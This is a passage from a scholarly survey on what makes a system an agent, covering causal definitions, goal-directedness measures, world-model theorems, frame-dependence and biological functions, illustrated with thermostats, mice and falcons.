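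3. Remove the downstream effects of the variable at the end of the arrow. If we put the mouse on a random square whichever way it turned, its decision rule should no longer depend on where the cheese was. If it still did, the mouse wasn't choosing for the sake of the effects.

If an arrow remains after step 2 but disappears in step 3, the variable at its start is a goal and the variable at its end is a decision. Decisions and goals connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

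Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. Every agent makes the best choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes. No agent switches between equally good rules for no reason. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. Each agent's decisions and goals form a separate group. A person and a robot that share a goal violate the last assumption, so the procedure counts them as one agent.

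The proof shows that the experiments can tell ideal agents apart from everything else. This helps check a diagram of a system, but it doesn't show that the definition is right, because the proof assumes what an agent is like. Under weaker assumptions, Kenton and colleagues expect the procedure to find every decision but perhaps also to mistake other things for decisions.

### The reversed heater

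Suppose someone swaps the heater in Section 1, which kept the room at 18 degrees with 0 degrees outside, for an equally powerful cooler and leaves the controller alone. The controller's term in the equation changes sign:

T′ = −0.1T − 0.9(20 − T) = 0.8T − 18

At 18 degrees, the room now cools at 3.6 degrees an hour. The controller runs the cooler harder as the room gets colder, so the temperature falls to 12.5 degrees after one hour and 0.2 after two. It keeps falling until the cooler reaches full power. Levine gives a similar example and concludes that a thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

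Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent, because it responds to the temperature but not to the effect of its own output on the temperature. They do count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, because designers who knew that the device would cool the room would have built it differently. Similarly, they hold that a program trained by trial and error usually isn't an agent if its policy no longer changes, but that the training process is. They consider it an important insight that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

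However, including the creator makes the test very easy to pass. A carpenter who cuts a wedge to hold a door open would have cut a thicker one for a bigger gap, so the wedge and the carpenter together pass, even though only the carpenter adapts. Section 9 discusses whether a designer or an evolutionary history can give a system goals of its own.

A controller that learns can meet the definition on its own, without its designers. Suppose it occasionally varies its output and records whether the room gets warmer or colder. After the heater is swapped for a cooler, it learns that running the device makes a cold room colder, so it turns the device off. The room still drifts down to the outdoor temperature, since a cooler can't warm it, but the definition only requires the controller to change what it does because its actions have different effects.

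In Section 6, a policy was a rule that covers every possible history of inputs and outputs. In that sense, the learning controller has a single policy throughout, which already includes what to do if running the device has made the room colder. But when Kenton and colleagues say that a policy changes, they mean the rule a system follows once it has finished learning. A modeller therefore has to decide what belongs to the policy and what belongs to the process that shapes it.

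*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism, using the example of a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and runs towards it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent if the modeller treats the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable, but finds one if the modeller calls it a mechanism, although the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

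### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the distinction by using ordinary causal graphs, and replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They follow Dennett in crediting a system with a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict what it does. Suppose their mouse has a utility of 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. They work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of competence. For each level, they choose the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. The probability of each action is then:

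P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / sum of the same expression over all actions

When β is zero, the mouse goes left or right at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably. The score compares the best of these predictions with guessing:

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [ln P(action) − ln(1 / number of options)]

For a mouse that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. The average of ln P is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. If a system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

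A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behavior just as well. The same problem arose with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-avoider in Section 3. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such scores a minus sign.

The fixed thermostat does very well on this measure. In a cold room, it always turns the heater on, which is the better of its two options for getting closer to 20 degrees, so it scores 0.69 for each such decision. After the swap, it always chooses the worse option and scores 0.69 again, or −0.69 with the minus sign. The score therefore describes behaviour under the conditions we observe and doesn't test whether the system would adapt if they changed. MacDermott and colleagues call this the measure's main drawback and suggest that calculating it under interventions might help.

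They also have to restrict which goals count. If a goal could refer to the system's own actions, any policy without randomness would get the highest possible score, just as the hour hand in Section 6 was uniquely optimal for an invented goal. So they recommend defining goals over other variables, such as where the cheese ends up.

### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) test the measure on awkward variations of the mouse example. In one variation there is no cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other. They argue that, without further qualification, the definition makes every system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

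MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their measure gives the opposite result. If a system's actions can't affect its utility, all policies achieve the same utility. The most random of them picks every action with equal probability, so the goal predicts the system's actions no better than guessing and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is then also the highest score available, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but zero is also the score for random behaviour when there is cheese, so it seems fair to say that none of these behaviours is goal-directed.

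A different problem is that a mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid also scores zero, as would Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole in Section 1. We could fix this by including trials with cheese, but the mouse's score would then depend on how many we included.

Rajcic and Søgaard's second variation replaces the mouse with a stone that cannot move. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues' result may already handle this case. It does, because nothing the stone does affects whether it gets the cheese. In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on how we formalise the example. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy again achieves the same utility and the score is zero. If it also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, the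 score can be positive, but that is a different goal.

### How finely to specify a goal

The result about utilities that a system can't affect doesn't help with Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece or any piece, might want to eat it now or later, or might just want to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition.

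An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. An agent had to cross a grid of 40 squares to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When the region was four squares long, the best policy scored 18.9 for the goal of reaching it and 35.4 for the best-fitting goal an algorithm found. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the goal for which its policy was optimal.

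They also proved that the measure can't score an ultimate goal higher than the means to it if those means are the only route. For example, if a mouse's movements affect its hunger only through cheese, the mouse scores at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving its hunger. Kenton and colleagues' procedure does better here, because we could give the mouse cheese that doesn't relieve its hunger and see whether it still learns where the cheese is. But each such experiment separates only the goals we thought to compare, so the objection still partly holds.

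In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice look for the same cheese. Each observes what the other does, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the usual methods of calculation don't apply. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. To find out which, the other mouse has to consider what the first one expects it to do. Game theory provides methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially.

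The loop among the actions disappears if we give each move its own time, because a mouse can then respond only to what the other has already done. Each mouse's best decision rule still depends on the other's, but Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanisms. Cooperation between the mice is a bigger problem for their account, because two mice with a shared goal would count as one agent. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Section 8 considers how much follows from this kind of dependence on the modeller.

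### Does pursuing a goal require an internal model?

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases a graded notion of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. It requires a system to act towards an objective, to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. It says a thermostat meets only the first requirement. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't mention representation, but adaptation may already imply it. Several theorems bear on whether it does, but "model" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that even within AI research, people use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator.

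Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They assumed that the regulator knows the exact state of the system, and called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy. Suppose the weather is freezing, cool or mild, and a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching to high, medium or low. The heater's setting is a simplified copy of the weather, which is all that "model" means here. A heater that always kept the room at 5 degrees would be just as good a regulator, because the outcome would be equally predictable.

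The theorem also proves less than its title suggests. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it only for the simplest of the best regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that other good regulators need not be models. For instance, a heater that tossed a coin between two equally good settings would not be a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that Conant and Ashby showed only that a regulator of this simplest kind must have a deterministic policy.

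Control theorists developed the idea into the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes it as a guide to a family of results, each of which gives conditions under which a controller contains a model of its environment. The heated room provides a simple example. To make it settle at 20 degrees instead of 18, we can add a component z that accumulates the error, and add its value to the heater's output:

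z′ = k(20 − T)

where k is a positive constant. The room can now come to rest only at 20 degrees, because z keeps changing at any other temperature. At 20 degrees, z equals 2 degrees an hour, which is exactly the heat lost through the walls. When there is no error, z stays constant, just as the outdoor temperature does. It is a model in the sense that part of the controller behaves like the disturbance it has to offset. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell every day, the controller would need a part that oscillated every 24 hours to hold the room at exactly 20.

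This model makes the controller perform worse when the heater is reversed. As long as the room is below 20 degrees, z grows and the controller runs the cooler even harder. The controller models the weather but not the effects of its own output.

Virgo and colleagues note that the 2025 work on the internal model principle requires a controller to observe everything it controls. Their own theorem doesn't require this, but it covers only systems that change in discrete steps without randomness. An observer first chooses which states of the system and its surroundings are acceptable. A good regulator can stay within these states forever if it starts in the right state. Virgo and colleagues prove that we can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as its sensors provide new information.

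Suppose a thermostat switches its heater on at 18 degrees and off at 20, and the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. At the start of each minute, the room is at 18 or 19 if the heater is on, and at 19 or 20 if it is off. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19, and "off" as the belief that it is at 19 or 20. If the room warms to 20, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief includes the true temperature.

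These models can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its belief never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and place systems like Beer's circle-catching agent in between. This is how they reconcile the theorem with machines that seem to work without a model. They stress that the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the system. The theory also allows a model to be wrong. If we swap the thermostat's heater for a cooler, we can still interpret the thermostat as believing that it controls a heater, though nothing that happens in the room can correct that belief.

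Richens and colleagues set a higher standard. For them, a model is an estimate of how likely each next state of the environment is, given its present state and the agent's action. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with rules that don't change. Their agent can take on many different goals, each consisting of up to n subgoals in sequence. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can then work out each probability P with an error of at most:

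√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the mouse on the ice has to make 100 attempts to go right, and its first move commits it to slipping either at most k times or more than k times. A competent mouse will choose "more than k" when k is below 25 and "at most k" otherwise, and the switch at 25 reveals that it slips a quarter of the time. According to the formula, the choices of an agent with δ = 0.1 reveal this probability to within 0.09 if it can handle 51 subgoals, and to within 0.05 if it can handle 201.

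The result doesn't apply to a thermostat with a single fixed goal. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at achieving goals for the very next step, it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from its policy. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the original assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

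The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that its policy determines the probabilities. It does not show that the agent uses them to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and situation would contain a world model in this sense, although it would never predict anything.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) is closer to the causal definition of agency, because it concerns agents that cope with changes in their environment. Levine explains the theorem with an agent that chooses between treatment A, which works only in patients with a hidden factor, and treatment B, which works only in patients without it. An experimenter varies how common the factor is and tells the agent each time. If the agent switches from B to A when a third of patients have the factor, it is acting as if A were twice as effective in patients with the factor as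 B is in patients without it. By repeating this with many kinds of change, the experimenter can recover a causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. But the agent has to do nearly as well as possible after every change, which is much more than Kenton and colleagues' definition requires.

The learning controller shows how little that definition requires. In a cold room, it has to turn its device on if the device is a heater and leave it off if the device is a cooler. Since the temperature is the same in both cases, something inside the controller must differ depending on which device it is running. To pass the test for this one change, the controller needs at least one bit of information about what its actions do. The fixed thermostat doesn't have that bit, however well it keeps an ordinary room warm.

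## Does dependence on the observer's choices make agency unreal?

Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this from goals to everything that agency requires. They split the last of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions in two, so that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

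### Two frames for one thermostat

The first choice is what to count as the system. Abel and colleagues mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. To find the source of an action, we also have to choose which causal variables to include. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the source is the ball if we consider only the ball and the wall, but it is the crane operator if we include the operator.

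We also need a standard for which goals are meaningful, since otherwise we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We have to choose which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, too. Abel and colleagues cite Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

The thermostat in the heated room of Section 1, which turns its heater down when the weather gets warmer, shows how much these choices matter. Here are two frames for it:

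| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Controller and heater | Controller and heater |
| Causal variables | Room temperature and heat output | Also the dial and the person who set it |
| Meaningful goal | Any outcome that the system protects from disturbances | Only an outcome that the system would still pursue if its actions had different effects |
| Adaptation | Any change in output when the input changes | Only a change in the rule that relates output to input |
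| Verdict | Agent | Not an agent |

In the first frame, the thermostat produces the heat, protects the room from the weather and changes its output to do so. In the second, the person who set the dial is the source of the thermostat's behavior, the thermostat would keep chilling the room if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, and its rule stays the same whatever the weather. Changing just one choice is enough to change the verdict. If we keep the first frame but count only changes of rule as adaptation, the thermostat is no longer an agent.

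People who use different frames agree about everything the thermostat does. They would draw the same temperature graph and make the same prediction about the cooler. But they ask different questions about the thermostat, and each person calls it an "agent" if the answer to their own question is yes.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and offer neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. Some of their claims are weaker than their title. On the source of action, for example, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases. That leaves open whether any plausible frame would deny that a person is an agent. Each condition for agency could also vary between frames without the combination varying. If a marble had a meaningful goal only in frames where it failed to adapt, it would be a non-agent in every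 frame.

### The best possible score depends on the boundary

Abel and colleagues rely partly on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) for their point about the boundary between agent and environment. The paper is about reinforcement learning, the training of programs by trial and error to earn rewards. Jiang considers a program that plays video games and shrinks each screen image before deciding what to do. We can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. The program works the same way in both cases, but the highest score a player could achieve may differ, because a player who sees the full image can distinguish situations that look identical in the smaller one.

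A guessing game shows how much the choice of boundary can matter. A coin lies under a cup, and a player wins a point for correctly calling heads or tails. If the boundary is drawn so that a player can respond to the coin, the best policy averages one point. If a player can respond only to the cup, the best policy averages half a point. Someone who always calls heads averages half a point, which is the best possible score with the second boundary but only half the best score with the first.

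Jiang lists the optimal policy and its value among the quantities that depend on the boundary, but the average score of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions does not depend on it. In an extreme case, we could put the results of all future coin tosses into the starting state of the environment. Nothing in the game would then be random, and the optimal policy would be that of a player who knew every result in advance.

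This affects several definitions from earlier sections. McGregor and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if no other policy would serve that goal better, and Kenton and colleagues assume in their proof that agents always make the best choice. We can't apply either standard until we have decided what the system could have responded to.

Jiang replaces a standard theorem with one whose assumptions and guarantees are the same for every boundary, rather than concluding that optimality is an illusion. For example, a program might predict a reward of 0.5 in two equally likely situations, one of which gives 1 and the other 0. If we count them as two situations, both predictions are wrong, and the standard theorem guarantees only that the program will average at least −0.5. If we count them as one situation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right and the guarantee rises to 0.5.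 Jiang's theorem guarantees 0.5 in both cases.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

The evidence that goals depend on a frame comes largely from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, as is the impossible success in Section 6. Abel and colleagues credit this result to papers by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng from 1998 and 2000. The theorem on deterministic policies showed that we can't avoid the problem just by requiring a goal that only one policy serves best.

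Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour is not enough to identify what it wants if we don't know how competent it is. They explain a policy by a reward function R, which represents what the system wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the system's skill and biases.

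Suppose a shopper always buys the cheaper of two identical jars of jam. We could say that the shopper wants to save money and is good at it, or that the shopper wants to waste money and always does the opposite of what would achieve this. The shopper might also want nothing and buy the cheaper jar regardless, or want only to make exactly these purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

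They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The "wants nothing" and "wants exactly these purchases" explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the shortest explanations there are. The explanation that the shopper wants to waste money is almost exactly as long as the one about saving it. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then:

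(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel, and the behaviour is the same.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which their favourite explanation was one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, but admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than the artificial ones because it has to describe human biases. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

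Watching the shopper in more shops wouldn't necessarily help, because someone who wanted to waste money and always failed would also buy the cheaper jar everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. They add that people must already share some such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's aims.

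The shopper who wants to waste money is the least worrying of these cases, because we could handle it by calling something a goal only if the system's choices tend to promote it. But this rule wrongly implies that a smoker who sincerely wants to quit and keeps failing doesn't have that goal. The difficulty is therefore most serious for systems that are moderately good at getting what they want, including people.

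### Velocity, choices and chess

Dependence on the observer's choices does not show that agency is unreal. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 moves at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, although a speed means nothing until we say what it is relative to. Similarly, it is a fact that the thermostat is an agent in the first frame and not in the second, because both verdicts follow from how it works.

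If we know the train's speed, we can convert the passenger's velocity from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for doing the same with verdicts on agency. Physicists also treat all steadily moving frames as equally good, whereas a frame in which a rock wants to be recognised as a rock seems worse than the others. If we allow every frame, almost anything will be an agent in some frame, so calling something an agent may be true but tell us very little.

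In Rovelli's *Agency in Physics* (2020), agency depends on our description but still has physical limits. Rovelli calls a system an agent when we leave its own causes out of our account. If we only want to know why a gas got warmer when something compressed it, a person pushing a piston and a wind driving air down a mountain are equally agents. But a system that chooses one of N alternatives also produces log₂ N bits of information, and Rovelli argues that this requires an increase in entropy.

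Rovelli's model of a choice is a warm object that occasionally passes some heat to one of N parts of its cooler surroundings. We can describe this as a choice only if we ignore the microscopic details that determine which part gets the heat. But there could be no choice without a temperature difference, however we described the system. The warm object has no goal, so this example supports the reality of choices in Rovelli's thin sense more than the reality of goals.

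*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends goals more directly. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, with black and white bars ten dots wide. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, we can describe the bars briefly and then list the exceptions at about ten bits each, which takes far fewer than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code takes about 730 bits plus the description of the bars. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, describing the bars saves nothing.

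This is also Dennett's answer to the objection in Section 6 that a being who could calculate the path of every atom wouldn't need to talk about beliefs and desires. In the Game of Life, a computer can be such a being, because one simple rule determines every cell. One could in principle build a chess-playing machine in that world out of gliders and other structures. Someone who knew what the machine was could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells. Dennett holds that this pattern in the machine's behavior is there even for an observer who doesn't need it to make predictions.

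The example supports Dennett less well than it seems to. The shortest exact description of what happens in the Game of Life may well be the starting position and the rule, and mentioning chess wouldn't make that any shorter. Thinking about chess mainly saves calculation, and only because we are willing to ignore most of the cells. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues on other grounds, drawn from the practice of data science, that Dennett's argument from compression needs revising.

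A pattern can also be real without being a goal. We can compress the marble's path into one short equation, so the path is a real pattern by Dennett's standard. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind. To defend realism about goals, we would need to show that descriptions in terms of goals do better than the alternatives on new cases. McAllister reads Dennett as requiring something like this, since a real pattern must be "projectable" as well as economical.

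Even then, two good descriptions might conflict. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different theories of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Suppose they predict whether she will order steak or lobster at 100 meals. Both are right 65 times, only Brown is right 15 times, only Jones is right 15 times, and both are wrong five times. Each is right 80% of the time, far better than guessing. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use those meals to improve their theory. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real and that the choice between them is up to the observer.

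The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions. For the same reason, the two theories of Ella aren't like two measurements of a passenger's velocity, and Dennett's realism about beliefs and goals is weaker than most people's realism about motion.

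### Who draws the observer's boundary?

Enactivists reject the idea that an observer must supply an agent's identity, because that idea would lead to the endless regress of observers described in Section 5. Barandiaran and colleagues take this argument from Hans Jonas, who pointed out that an artefact gets its identity from people. A clock counts as one thing because people remember and use it as one thing. But those people must have identities of their own. Jonas concluded that the identity of a living thing is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

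One reply is that the regress could end in a circle, with two people each recognising the other as an individual. Jonas could answer that neither could go first, because each would have to exist as an observer before recognising anyone.

A better reply is that a reference frame doesn't need an observer. The passenger would be moving at 105 kilometres an hour relative to the track even if nobody had ever measured it. Similarly, a boundary can be just a list of what is inside and outside, and we can work out what follows from the list without asking who wrote it. The regress therefore counts against the view that agents exist only because other agents recognise them, but it doesn't refute Abel and colleagues, who hold only that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame.

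Enactivists can still ask what makes one list better than another. They answer that a living system's organisation marks its boundary by separating the processes that keep one another going from those that don't. This is best understood as a proposal for choosing frames. Some choices remain, since the modeller often decides what counts as modulation, as Barandiaran and colleagues concede.

In *Situated Agency*, McGann argues from an enactive position that there is rarely a single complete description of what someone is doing. People usually act under several norms at once, such as their own intentions, the rules of a meeting and the demands of a job, and observers with different interests and skills notice different norms. But McGann denies that this makes agency a matter of convenience, since the norms limit which descriptions make sense.

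### Frames that agree

A principled rule for selecting frames would settle much of this dispute, provided that the verdicts remained stable across all the reasonable choices it left open. We would have to fix the rule before looking at the verdicts, because otherwise we could keep only the frames that gave the answers we wanted. If bacteria then counted as agents in nearly all the remaining frames and marbles in almost none, the difference between them would not depend on anyone's preferences. If the verdict on the thermostat still changed from frame to frame, we could reasonably treat the thermostat as a borderline case.

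Abel and colleagues suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain, and leave comparing this with other principles to later work. Earlier sections described several others, including boundaries that a system produces itself, boundaries that maximise semantic information, and Markov blankets. If such different principles led us to the same systems, that would be good evidence that we had found something real, just as agreement between different dating methods gives us confidence in a rock's age.

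A rule that selects frames by prediction and one based on self-maintenance may draw an agent's boundary in different places. McGann describes how the psychologist Roger Barker and colleagues observed children going about their lives in a small American town. They could predict some aspects of the children's behaviour better from whether a child was in a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game than from that child's own tendencies. For those aspects, the prediction rule might draw the boundary around the whole class, while the self-maintenance rule would more naturally draw it around each child. However, McGann leaves open whether an institution could also maintain itself well enough to be an agent.

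## What could make a goal the system's own?

A falcon can fail to catch a pigeon. Its muscles and the air obey the laws of physics whether it catches the pigeon or misses, so the standard it fails to meet is not a law of nature. Philosophers have looked for that standard in how the falcon stays alive, what its ancestors did, what learning or a designer has made it do, and the surroundings that guide it.

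Much of this work is about the functions of body parts, which are not quite the same as goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that a heart can succeed or fail at pumping blood but isn't an agent. So an account of functions might explain why a hunt can fail without explaining why catching pigeons is the falcon's own goal.

### Parts that keep the whole going

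On the simplest account, a part's function is any causal role it plays in a larger system. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* lists this as one of the two accounts that have dominated the debate since the 1980s. The account has trouble distinguishing what a part does from what it ought to do. For example, a fatty deposit in an artery plays a causal role in heart attacks, but causing them isn't its function.

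Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start with a candle flame. Its heat vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning and draws in fresh oxygen. Burning therefore maintains the conditions for more burning, a circular dependence they call organisational closure. They argue that this closure helps explain why the flame exists and gives it a norm, since the flame has to keep doing these things or go out.

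The flame's parts have no functions, however, because they don't have different jobs, any more than the molecules of the tornado in Section 5 do. For Mossio and colleagues, a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the whole system.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system produces distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

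The heart keeps the body alive by circulating blood, and the body grows and nourishes the heart. Oxygen also keeps the body alive, but the body doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional.

A heart that has stopped pumping no longer maintains anything, but we still want to say that it should be pumping. Mossio and colleagues derive this standard from the ways in which organisms of the same class can stay alive. For humans, all of these ways require blood circulation, but not all require sight, so a person who goes blind can reorganise their life around other senses. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that how we define the class depends on the context. The norm for a failed part therefore depends partly on the class we compare the organism with, and not only on what the organism is doing now.

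### From "must" to "ought"

The main objection to basing norms on self-maintenance is that it only determines what a system must do to continue, not what it ought to do. A forest fire must keep reaching new trees or it will go out, but nobody concludes that it ought to reach them. To get an "ought", we seem to need a further premise, that it is good for the thing to continue, and chemistry doesn't provide that premise for bacteria any more than for fires.

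Enactivists can reply that a living thing stops existing if its processes fail, whereas a pencil that falls over is still a pencil. Barandiaran says that the norms of living things must be satisfied "without any law-like guarantee". In the protocell of Section 5, the other processes determine how fast each process must work, so no observer needs to set the standard.

This reply explains how a protocell can fail and why the standard is its own, but it doesn't show that the protocell has any reason to continue. A norm in the sense of Section 1 may not require such a reason. A move can be bad by the standards of chess even if nobody has any reason to play chess. But in this sense a flame has a norm too, as Mossio and colleagues accept. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude flames from agency because they think an agent must also regulate its exchanges with its environment.

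The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to derive morality from self-maintenance. Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* uses the organisational account to defend the view that moral goodness is an instance of a natural goodness also found in plants and animals. Moral standards are supposed to give people reasons to meet them, but the fact that something helps an organism maintain itself doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to do it.

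### What ancestors did

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. For example, hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from hearts being there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leaking gas hose that poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is still there because it poisons people, but poisoning people isn't its function.

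Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this problem by appealing to natural selection. On their selected-effect accounts, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that led selection to favour it. Hearts helped our ancestors reproduce by pumping blood, not by making noise, so pumping is the function even of a heart too diseased to pump. Similarly, a falcon's chase is for catching prey because earlier chases that caught prey helped the falcon's ancestors survive and reproduce.

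The main objection to the selected-effect account is that it makes functions depend on facts with no present effect. Two hearts with exactly the same structure would beat in the same way even if only one had evolved, yet only the evolved one would have a function. Mossio and colleagues add that a trait that has become useless keeps its function on this account, whereas they would say only that it used to have one. They would also say that a new mutation that helps an animal today already has a function, which the selected-effect account denies because selection hasn't yet acted on it.

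Millikan and Neander reply that if we look only at present benefits, we can't distinguish a trait's function from a lucky side effect. A nose evolved to warm the air but not to hold up glasses, even though it does both. Mossio and colleagues allow that holding up glasses may be a secondary function of the nose, if it contributes to a more complex way of staying alive.

The reply gives a good reason to care about history, and a fact can be real without having a present effect of its own. For example, a genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in where it came from. But if a goal is supposed to help explain current behaviour, history alone doesn't provide one. Selection history explains how falcons came to hunt, while explaining what a falcon will do next still requires facts about its present nerves and muscles.

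### What learning and training add

The difference between selection, which shapes a population, and learning, which shapes an individual, is central to Fred Dretske's theory of action, developed in works including *Machines, Plants, and Animals* (1999). His example of a plant is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Something inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change, much as something inside a thermostat tracks the temperature and turns on the heater. But evolution set up the connection in the plant, and an engineer set it up in the thermostat.

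As Butlin explains, Dretske counts an output as an action only if the system learned to produce it in response to an inner state, and learned this partly because that state correlates with something in the system's surroundings. A bird that tries red pellets and finds them tasty may learn to peck at them whenever it sees them. The bird's own experience has connected seeing red pellets with pecking, so its pecking counts as an action, unlike the responses of the plant and the thermostat.

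Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should be necessary if evolution or design can set up the same connection. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it assumes the conclusion. A better answer is that a learned connection exists because of what happened to this particular bird. But the bird learned to peck because the pellets tasted good, and they probably tasted good because of how its ancestors evolved. So learning can make pecking the bird's own way of getting pellets without making the goal of getting them its own.

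Butlin also argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It meets the conditions but doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore requires the learning process to be sensitive to an output's later effects.

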